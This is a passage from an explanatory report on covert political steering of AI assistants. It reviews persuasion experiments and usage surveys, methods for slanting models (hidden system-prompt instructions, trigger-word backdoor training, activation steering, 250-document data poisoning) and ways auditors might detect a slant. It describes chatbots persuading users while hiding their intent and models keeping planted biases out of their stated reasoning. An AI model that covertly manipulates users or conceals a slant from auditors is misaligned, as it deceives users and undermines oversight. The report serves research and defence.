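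People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in any given sentence. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so laziness alone does not explain the difference. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effects on attitudes were 0.22 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one, slightly above what Velez and colleagues found on a related question three years later.

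Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, repeated the test with 2,582 people and more political topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. That is as large as the effect of an openly persuasive conversation in other studies. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

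One experiment also gave some participants the assistant's arguments as a plain list before they wrote. The list had less effect than the suggestions, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. People who write with an AI stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones on the screen. They may then take what they have written as evidence of what they think. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism or show whether the effect lasts.

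Jakesch and colleagues point out that other people read what users write. A slanted writing assistant could therefore produce propaganda that real people post under their own names, giving an operator both the text and its distribution. Changing someone's mind in conversation may not change what they post. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots persuaded people of conspiracy theories but had little effect on the mock social media posts those people then wrote. A writing assistant, however, has to be present while the user is writing, and most people rarely write about the death penalty.

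### Hidden promotion, from search results to chatbots

Concern about covert steering began with search engines. *The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched an election, in some cases one in a country they knew little about, using a mock search engine whose results favoured one candidate. The biased rankings shifted their preferences by 20% or more. When the researchers moved a page supporting the other candidate near the top of the results, participants showed no sign of noticing the bias.

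A search engine can only reorder pages that other people wrote, while an assistant also writes its own text. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the two in an online bookshop. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five recent models from different companies, and the models' effects did not differ significantly.

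| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

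The detection score is the fraction of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero. The score is lower than the share of participants who suspected something. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% of participants reported some bias, compared with 22.3% when it did not.

Ranking had almost no effect in the book experiment because a sponsored book was no better or worse than the others, and its position gave readers no reason to want it. Ranking did have an effect in the election experiments, where the top pages contained arguments for one candidate and the order determined which arguments people read. An outsider who plants pages for an assistant to find also relies on changing which arguments people read.

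In the bookshop experiment, a chatbot that openly promoted sponsored books was 34 percentage points more successful than one that only listed them first, while a chatbot that hid its promotion was 14 points more successful. Concealment therefore removed about 60% of the added effect, mainly because the chatbot held back its strongest techniques. These included casting doubt on rival books and describing them briefly and without enthusiasm, both of which were more strongly correlated with success than praise for the sponsored book was. The chatbots rarely invented claims outright. A political assistant could use the same techniques by describing one policy in a warm paragraph and its alternative in a dry sentence with a caveat.

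The effect is unlikely to be as large in an election. A reader who wants a novel has no loyalty to most of the 5,500 on offer and will probably enjoy several of them, so a small push can decide which one they pick. The readers also chose on the spot, at the chatbot's suggestion. Most voters in a national election already lean towards a party, hear from many other sources and vote days or weeks after any conversation, and few people expect an assistant to tell them how to vote. Salvi and colleagues tested only one session and one kind of product.

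The closest political equivalent is a choice between options the voter knows nothing about, such as candidates for a local judgeship. A voter who asks for help choosing between six of them is in nearly the same position as the reader, and if the ballot does not name parties, there is no party loyalty to overcome. A covert operator might find it easier to influence many such minor contests than one presidential race.

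### Whether users notice, and whether it matters

Most people in these experiments didn't notice the slant, though the studies asked about it in different ways. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 10% of people who agreed with the suggestions noticed that they were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed. About three-quarters of participants in the follow-up called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' study recognised the bias most often, at 54%, perhaps because the chatbots argued more bluntly.

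People can come to trust an assistant more while it misleads them. In work by Costello and colleagues, participants whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory reported greater trust in AI and rated the chatbot as more informative than those whose chatbot argued against one.

In the UBI trial, the only one of these studies that followed users for weeks, steered users agreed slightly more (by about 0.12 SD) that the platform seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. An openly persuasive conversation raised the same suspicions by more than 1.2 SD, so hiding the intent did reduce suspicion. Steered users were also a little less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. They trusted it no less and sent about as many messages as other users, although the weekly payment gave them a reason to stay. A commercial assistant with strong competitors might still lose customers over a slant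 that few of them could describe.

Noticing the bias or being warned about it gave people little protection. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as those who did not, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. In the bookshop experiment, labels and a warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. In the writing experiments, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes.

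One kind of warning did make ChatGPT less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT openly tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

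Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the partisan warning, a 28% smaller drop (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the partisan warning. A general notice that AI systems may be biased made no detectable difference. People who read the partisan warning wrote more and argued back more, so the warning seems to have made them resist the chatbot rather than ignore it.

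This may explain why the other warnings failed. They told people that a slant existed but did not identify an opponent to resist. If so, the usual disclaimer under a chat window that an assistant can make mistakes will do little against covert steering, while a news story that ties an assistant to a political party could do more. Such a story would also make honest answers less persuasive, since DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful and the warning still made it less convincing.

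Exposure would therefore not end an owner's influence on people who keep using the assistant. By this estimate, about 70% of that influence would remain even among supporters of the other party, who have the most reason to resist. But the study used a single short conversation, and participants could not switch to a competitor's product. An owner can steer only people who keep using the assistant, and the study also reduced participants' willingness to have another such conversation with an AI by 0.20 SD.

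## Surveys and usage records

The referendum example assumed that 2% of an assistant's users would ask about the vote. That figure can be checked against surveys, in which people report what they do, and usage records, in which researchers classify real conversations.

### How many people use assistants

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Both may also overstate the number of people, because one person can have several accounts, as Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues note in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025),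 a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists.

AI-written summaries in search results reach people who never open a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Roughly a quarter of all respondents used chatbots daily, about half used them at all, and six in ten read AI summaries at the top of search results. Google says AI Mode, a version of its search engine that works like a chatbot, has over a billion monthly users.

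Outsiders can try to influence any answer that draws on web pages, and such answers are becoming more common. OpenAI said in 2026 that use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. Breaking news should give outsiders their best chance, but Google turns off its AI summaries for some news searches, especially those about developing stories, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

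### What people report in surveys

Far fewer people use chatbots for news than for other things. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, while 13% of all adults used them for news. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. In 2026, 10% used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called it their main source. Press Gazette reports that chatbot use for news was not rising in the UK or the US.

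Survey results depend heavily on the question. In August 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,153 US adults how often they got news from AI chatbots. *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 9% answered "often" or "sometimes", 16% "rarely" and 75% "never". The share who get news from chatbots is therefore 9% or 25%, depending on whether "rarely" counts.

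For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had researched current affairs or political issues with one before the election, which is 13% of all eligible voters. But when the survey asked the same sample where they had got political information in the previous four weeks, only 9% chose chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media.

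In a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults on 12–18 October 2026, shortly before the midterms, 8% said they were using chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Learning candidates' positions and checking facts were among the most common purposes. If about half of adults use chatbots, that is roughly one chatbot user in six.

In Britain, Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* surveyed 2,005 adults between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before local and devolved elections. Lepper (2026) reports that one in five had used an AI service to find out about the elections. The poll counted Google's AI summaries as well as chatbots, which may explain the higher figure. In the week before the Scottish election that May, *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, by Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, found that 71% of respondents never used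 chatbots for election purposes, while 7% had used one to help decide how to vote. Someone steering an assistant would gain most from reaching that 7%.

People who get news from chatbots also differ from the average voter. In the Reuters Institute's survey, they made up 17% of the youngest age group and 5% of the oldest. They also made up 16% of people on the far left, 15% of those on the far right, and 19% of those extremely interested in news. Many chatbot news users may therefore already have firm views, which would make a slanted answer less effective.

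### What people type into assistants

Usage records don't rely on people's memory, but the largest study has no category for politics. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, dated May 2024 to June 2025, into 24 topics. "Seeking Information" made up 24% of use by the end of that period, but the study does not separate questions about politicians from questions about other people. OpenAI has not since published a figure for political use. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes people asking how to register and where to vote, but gives no numbers.

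In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) searched directly for politics in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. WildChat contains conversations with free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to release their data. LMSYS-Chat comes from a site for comparing models, and ShareChat contains conversations that users published through a link. Figures for Claude come from Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) and from *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses data that Anthropic released in 2026.

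| Conversations | Period | Analysis | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, elections only | 2024 | Anthropic | Under 0.5% |
| Claude, United States | April–May 2026 | *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* | About 0.5% |
| WildChat | April 2023–July 2025 | Zu | 3.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat | April–August 2023 | Zu | 3.9% |
| ShareChat | April 2023–October 2025 | Zu | 18.7% |

None of these is a random sample of assistant users. ShareChat's high figure probably reflects what people like to show others, so WildChat is a better guide to ordinary use. Zu also defined politics broadly enough to include help with a benefits form. Elections and voting accounted for only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about 0.16% of all its conversations.

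Across the three collections, 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 9% expressed an opinion or argued. In WildChat, only 8% of political conversations contained a stated position. Based on these figures, users seem more open to influence than the survey figures on the far left and right suggest, although people who ask a neutral question may already have made up their minds.

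The share of WildChat conversations about politics also varied by region, from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. It was 4.0% in countries classed as authoritarian or not free and 3.1% in democratic or free ones. Zu suggests that people may use assistants where other information is scarce or censored, but also that where few people have access to assistants, those who do may be unusually political. If the first explanation is right, slanted answers could matter most where people have few other sources to check them against.

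### Why surveys and records disagree

One in six chatbot users looked for election information in October, but politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude that spring. Both can be true because surveys measure the share of people and usage records measure the share of conversations. If 100 people each have five conversations a week during a six-week campaign, and 16 of them ask one question about the election, then 16 of the 3,000 conversations are political, or about 0.5%.

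Memory and wording add to the difference. People may forget asking a chatbot a brief question, or may not think of a chatbot as a "source" the way they think of television, which would explain the two British answers.

How studies classify conversations matters as much. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's study of how people use its AI products puts voting in the same category as licences, taxes and fines. The Claude data list geopolitics separately from politics, so a question about a war may not count towards the 0.5%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers could not see how often the Nigerians discussed current affairs when they used OpenAI's categories, only when they let an algorithm group the conversations without fixed topics.

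Political subjects also come up during other tasks. The Claude data classify each conversation by its main subject, while Zu counted a conversation as political if any message in it was. In WildChat, the political share rose from 2.6% of conversations with one user message to 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Classifier errors may also have inflated Zu's figures. In a test sample, human coders disagreed with about 23% of the classifier's political labels, while the classifier missed only 8% of the messages the coders considered political.

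### From conversations to people per week

A share of conversations can be converted into a number of people, with some assumptions. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. Assuming five user messages per conversation, each person has about five conversations a week. The table applies this rate to OpenAI's 1.2 billion users and assumes that people who discuss politics do so twice a week.

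| Step | Using Claude's 0.5% | Using WildChat's 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a week: 1.2 billion × 5 | 6 billion | 6 billion |
| Political conversations | 30 million | 198 million |
| People, at two political conversations each | 15 million | 99 million |
| Share of users | 1.25% | 8.25% |

The lower estimate may be too low for ChatGPT, because people use Claude much more for programming. The higher one includes benefits forms and tax questions, where a propagandist may have little to gain. Either way, the audience is tens of millions of people a week, but they are spread over every country and political subject. In the eight-week trial, even immigration came up in only 0.3% of conversations.

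The October survey is the closest match for the referendum example. If one in six users looks for election information, about one in eight of them would have to ask about the referendum itself for the assumed 2% to be right. If all of them did, as might happen when nothing else is on the ballot, the owner's total would rise from 180,000 to about 1.5 million person-points. Questions about where to vote would add nothing to that total, and in the United States ChatGPT now answers them using data compiled with election officials. No survey or usage record covers a subject as local as the port.

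### Peaks that an average hides

A topic that takes up 5% of conversations for one week and 0.1% for the other 51 averages about 0.2% over the year. An owner can add a line to the system prompt for that week, so the peak matters more than the average.

Recorded peaks before elections are smaller than this. Anthropic reported that election-related use of Claude rose from under 0.5% to just over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 US election. In May 2026, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in eight states holding primaries, compared with 22 states that voted later. Few people vote in primaries, and the analysis projected a national share of about 0.7% for the November midterms.

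Zu found a sharper rise in November 2024, when the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner. The political share of American conversations rose by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point elsewhere. Voting was over by then, so slanted answers could not have changed the result, but they could have changed whether people accepted it.

People rarely turn to assistants first in a crisis. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a 2025 Pew survey in which 1% of US adults turned first to a chatbot for breaking news, compared with 36% for a preferred news organisation, 28% for a search engine and 19% for social media. People seem to consult chatbots afterwards. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the most common news use was asking a follow-up question, which 42% of users did. This fits the Zelensky stories, in which social media posts led people to search for more.

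### Who trusts the answers

The Reuters Institute found that 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who used chatbots and 17% among those who did not. The 44% figure is more relevant to steering because only users can receive a slanted answer.

Luettgau and colleagues cite a survey in which people trusted AI about as little as they trusted politicians and social media influencers. However, the Reuters Institute found that trust predicts use much better for chatbots than for social media, where people often come across news by accident. A propagandist's post therefore reaches many people who distrust the platform, while an assistant's answers mainly reach people who chose to ask.

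British surveys have found different levels of trust in chatbots' political information. Among people who had used chatbots for political information in 2024, 87% found them accurate and 62% considered them politically neutral. In Scotland in 2026, only 13% of all respondents thought the information completely or very accurate, and 40% agreed that it was biased. Belief in bias was highest among people under 35, so Luxton and colleagues describe the heaviest users as the most sceptical. But they compared age groups, and some of the sceptical young people could be ones who avoid chatbots.

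Trust in an ordinary assistant may be reasonable. Luettgau and colleagues also had 1,147 UK residents research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups' beliefs became more accurate by about the same amount. In a follow-up, GPT-4o instructed to argue for one side changed beliefs no more than the unmodified version. The larger persuasion experiments found otherwise, but this study mainly measured belief in specific true and false statements, which may be harder to shift than support for a policy.

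### How often people check the sources

In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These percentages include people who never use the service for news. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so about four in ten of those users say they click through regularly. The answers are self-reported, and people may exaggerate how often they click through because it sounds responsible.

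Chatbot users were more likely than the others to click because they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. Checking sources could expose an outsider whose planted page looks like propaganda, but a respectable-looking fake institute might pass. It protects users less against an assistant's owner who selects true facts, because every link can lead to a genuine article that supports the answer while opposing evidence never appears.

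## Laboratory tests of slanting a model and of detecting the slant

The referendum example assumed that 90% of an assistant's answers on the topic are slanted if its owner is steering it, and 5% if an outsider is. Experiments show how much models' answers change when someone tries to slant them, and whether anyone outside the company could detect it. Many of these experiments used small models and political questionnaires, so their percentages do not apply to a commercial assistant. The experiments are better evidence of what each method costs and how precisely it works.

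### Instructions in the prompt

Adding an instruction to the system prompt is quick, but not every model follows it. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art. They used the system prompt to instruct each model to answer from a left-wing or a right-wing position, then compared the number of yes answers in the two conditions.

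Most models, including GPT-4.1, barely shifted. Spelling out the left-wing or right-wing position on nine issues, from gun control to healthcare, made little difference. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a small Gemma model, which shifted clearly on both kinds of freedom.

Examples shifted the models' answers much more than instructions did, mainly on economic questions. The researchers put four political questions, already answered from the left or the right, into the user's message before the test question. The shift grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine. An owner could add such examples too, because it controls everything the model receives.

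However, part of this shift may not have been political. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the test questions, so that a yes meant less freedom, most models moved in the wrong direction. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models still followed the ideology. The researchers suspect that models had seen similar questionnaires in training.

Recording only yes-or-no answers also misses much of what a system prompt can do, since a model can give the same answer but cite different facts to support it. In the UBI trial, a hidden instruction was enough to make DeepSeek V3.2 argue against the user's view. A model that ignores the label "right-wing" may still follow an instruction to emphasize jobs and leave out the flood study.

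### Further training

An owner can also build the slant into a model through further training, which leaves no instruction to leak. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this to make models that slant their output only when a chosen name appears. They took a small model that summarises news articles and had a second model rate how positive each summary was. The training rewarded accurate summaries of every article, but rewarded positive summaries only if the article contained a trigger word. The main trigger was "Bolshevik", which stood in for the name of a politician or company.

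The original model wrote positive summaries of 41.2% of the test articles. The slanted model did so for 65.3% of articles with the trigger and 40.3% of those without it. Its score for matching human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 on articles with the trigger. Each run used a single graphics card, and the researchers aimed to finish it within a day. The method did not need any existing propaganda about the subject, so it would also work for a politician nobody has written about yet.

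The slant was precise but far from complete. On four other collections of text, the share of positive summaries rose by 2.5 to 23.5 percentage points. If an owner's steering slanted only 24 more answers in 100, the total in the referendum example would fall from 180,000 to 48,000 person-points, slightly below the total for direct generation. A modern model would probably do better. The small models of the time could also be clumsy. One that generated news stories followed the killing of a lion with praise for "fantastic protection measures".

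Training a model on selected text can shift its politics without any such reward. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model. The researchers trained one copy on political text from Wikipedia and another on matching text from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. They then had both copies debate simulated users with different political views and recorded how often each copy adopted the user's position.

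The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia version was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right. The test measures whose arguments a model accepts, which may differ from its answers to someone who expresses no opinion.

### Changes inside the running model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read. Someone who runs the model can alter these numbers while it writes. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the model 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and looked for differences in its attention heads, the components that pick out relevant information from earlier words. Using only the activations of the most informative head, they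 could tell the two kinds of text apart 90% of the time.

For each of the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total, they calculated the average activation for liberal texts and for conservative texts. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, which they scaled to a length of one. They then changed the head's output at every step:

new output = old output + α × σ × v

Here σ is how much the head's activations normally vary in that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. Pushing in the opposite direction makes the model more conservative.

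With α at 25, the model's answers to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, shifted as intended for all 11 wordings of the request. The directions came from English texts but also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The method needs no retraining, and a leaked system prompt would not reveal it.

Steering also damaged the model in some languages. When the researchers steered it in the liberal direction, the average number of unusable answers rose from 0 to 1.4 in English, but from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish. Users would soon notice an assistant that failed to answer half of their political questions. The method is also less precise than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, because it shifts the model's answers generally rather than on one subject. Gurgurov and colleagues steered only one small model, and a larger one might be damaged less.

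### The 250-document result

An outsider who wants to slant what a model learns has to plant text instead. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text this takes. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each planted document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

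In models of every size tested, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to plant a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

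At 0.1 cents per generated article, 250 documents would cost 25 cents, and the Pravda network publishes that many in under 40 minutes. An attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, as Anthropic points out in its account of the experiment. Anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer instead of adding more documents. The effect must also survive the rest of the training. Souly and colleagues planted a second trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that it slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

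### Why a political belief is harder to plant

The trigger phrase rarely appears in ordinary text, so nothing else in the training data contradicted the planted documents. A planted claim about who started a war would compete with everything else in the training data about that war. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the training text of three families of models with the models' positions on eight policy issues. The political skew of the text correlated strongly with the position of most models before they were trained to be assistants. If a model's views depend on the overall balance of its training text, 250 documents will not change its view of a well-covered subject, though they could matter more in a data void.

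A belief also has to show up in answers to questions the attacker never anticipated, whereas the gibberish only had to follow one fixed phrase. An attacker who wants to influence ordinary users can't rely on a trigger phrase, because users would never type it.

Researchers have also planted preferences that don't need a trigger, using much more planted text. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers trained models on data that included planted text favouring one of two products, or one of two answers to a factual question. The models favoured the same product or answer when asked for a comparison, even after the training that turns a model into an assistant. The planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, over 600 times its share for the largest models in the 250-document experiment.

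For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens. That is about nine million documents of the average length used by Souly and colleagues, or two and a half years of the Pravda network's output. Far fewer documents could be enough if instilling a belief, like planting the gibberish trigger, depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. The 250-document experiment is a reason to take this possibility seriously, but it did not test whether beliefs work this way.

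*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) applies a similar test to lower doses, down to 0.001% of the training data, and to planted text that is harder to recognise. The researchers checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen side than to the same sentence with the names swapped. This can detect a very slight preference, but a model may assign the favourable sentence a higher probability without ever writing it for a user. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the largest model in the 250-document experiment.

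*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports on models that had finished their initial training and were then trained on false statements, such as that ice hockey uses a ball instead of a puck. Their answers changed in abrupt steps rather than gradually, and answers about some facts changed sooner than others after the same exposure. When all the new text was false, the change appeared after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A model's owner could train it on nothing but false text, but an outsider couldn't.

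Research on training data therefore provides little support for the 5% figure in the referendum example when outsiders are doing the steering. Planting pages for an assistant to find in a search avoids most of these difficulties, because the pages only have to compete with the other search results. A government may be able to shift the overall balance of the training text through the media it controls.

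### Comparing a model's answers over time

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that can show whether an assistant's answers have changed. The auditor asks the assistant the same few questions many times, saves the answers, and repeats the process at a later date. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the auditor measures how similar the averages from the two dates are.

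Answers vary from one conversation to the next anyway, so the auditor has to know how much variation to expect by chance. For each question, the test shuffles the answers from both dates, deals them into two new groups and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times:

p = shuffles with averages no more similar than the real ones ÷ all shuffles

If p is below 0.05, chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, and the auditor flags a change.

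In one experiment, the modified system prompts told models to believe a conspiracy theory and let it guide their answers without mentioning it. The auditor asked only five general political questions. For GPT-4o mini, the test detected all 62 modified prompts and raised no false alarms on 38 unmodified ones. With prompts that gave the model a religious belief, it detected 73 of 77 and raised one false alarm on 23 unmodified prompts. It also made no errors with Grok 4's long published prompt and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

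These numbers make detection look easier than it would be in practice. The test shows that answers have changed but not that they have become more political, and even a typo in the system prompt can set it off. Companies update their assistants often, so harmless changes would set off many alarms. An auditor who followed 50 topics would also get two or three false alarms a week by chance if they ran the test weekly. The test needs answers saved before the steering began, so it can't reveal a slant that was there from the start. Kröger and Barkett tried it only on changes to the system prompt.

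### Comparing answers to matching questions

Another approach needs no earlier answers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request about two subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 wrote a long and forceful list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a shorter criticism of particular laws and movements. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, which is why the researchers call this bias "only detectable in aggregate".

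They used 50 such pairs and had another model grade the answers. Sentiment consistency measures how evenly a model treats the two sides in tone and framing, and helpfulness consistency measures how fully it does what the user asked. A good model needs to score well on both, because a model could do well on the first by being equally evasive about everything, or on the second by writing whatever one-sided text the user wants.

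| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The last row shows the effect of training Qwen on about 1,000 prompts. For each topic, the researchers had a model write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and rewarded Qwen most for answers midway between the two. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but evasive answer received almost no reward. On a separate test of whether a model helps both sides equally, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%.

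Whoever chooses the two reference answers also chooses the middle, so an owner could move the target to one side and train a slant with about the same effort. The experiment does not show that the training would remove a slant planted on a single name, because it started from a model with an ordinary lean. Because the 50 pairs concern American politics, an auditor would have to write new ones for the port.

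Intent is harder to establish than bias. Grok 4.3 scored 22 points lower on sentiment than Grok 4.1 Fast, and an outsider can measure that gap without learning whether anyone at xAI intended it. Phan and colleagues found that leading models often answered much like a model instructed to seem neutral while pushing a partisan view. An owner caught steering could therefore plausibly claim the slant was accidental.

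### What a model's stated reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might reveal a hidden slant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail of an application at a time, checked whether the decision changed, and then looked for that detail in the model's reasoning.

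Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. When religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debts as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

The researchers also planted 40 secret biases in a Gemma model through its system prompt and told it to keep them out of its reasoning. Their method caught 34 of them. Because it compares the model's decisions, it does not depend on the model explaining them accurately. However, it can only find biases that a person or another model has chosen for testing, and political answers are harder to compare than yes-or-no loan decisions. For users, a reasonable-sounding explanation is weak evidence that an answer is unbiased.

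### Assistants that drift towards the user

The user's wording also slants the answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for example about "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The models' positions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the wording suggested. Changing the wording reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven downloadable models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones.

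Telling the model about the user's politics had a similar effect. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for the downloadable models.

This drift may weaken a planted slant for users who oppose it, because their wording pulls the answer back towards their own view. It would give less protection to people who ask neutral questions, and for supporters the drift and the slant would push in the same direction. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test a steered model, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

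The finding also suggests a way to combine the two methods of influence. A propagandist whose ordinary posts get people to adopt a loaded term may also change the answers those people get when they use the term with an assistant. This would require no access to the assistant and no planted pages, though these studies did not test it either.

### Who could detect what

A single user is unlikely to recognise a slant unless it is blunt, because they have no other answers to compare theirs with. Outside auditors can compare answers, but what they can learn depends on how the model was steered.

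| Method of steering | What an outside auditor could find | What only the owner can see |
|---|---|---|
| New line in the system prompt | A change, if the auditor saved earlier answers | The line and who added it |
| Training that slants every political answer | A lean, but not whether it was intended | The training text and rewards |
| Training that slants one subject | Nothing, unless the auditor tests that subject | The same |
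| Altered activations | Changed or broken answers | The alteration |
| Planted training text | A false or slanted answer | Whether the text was in the training data |

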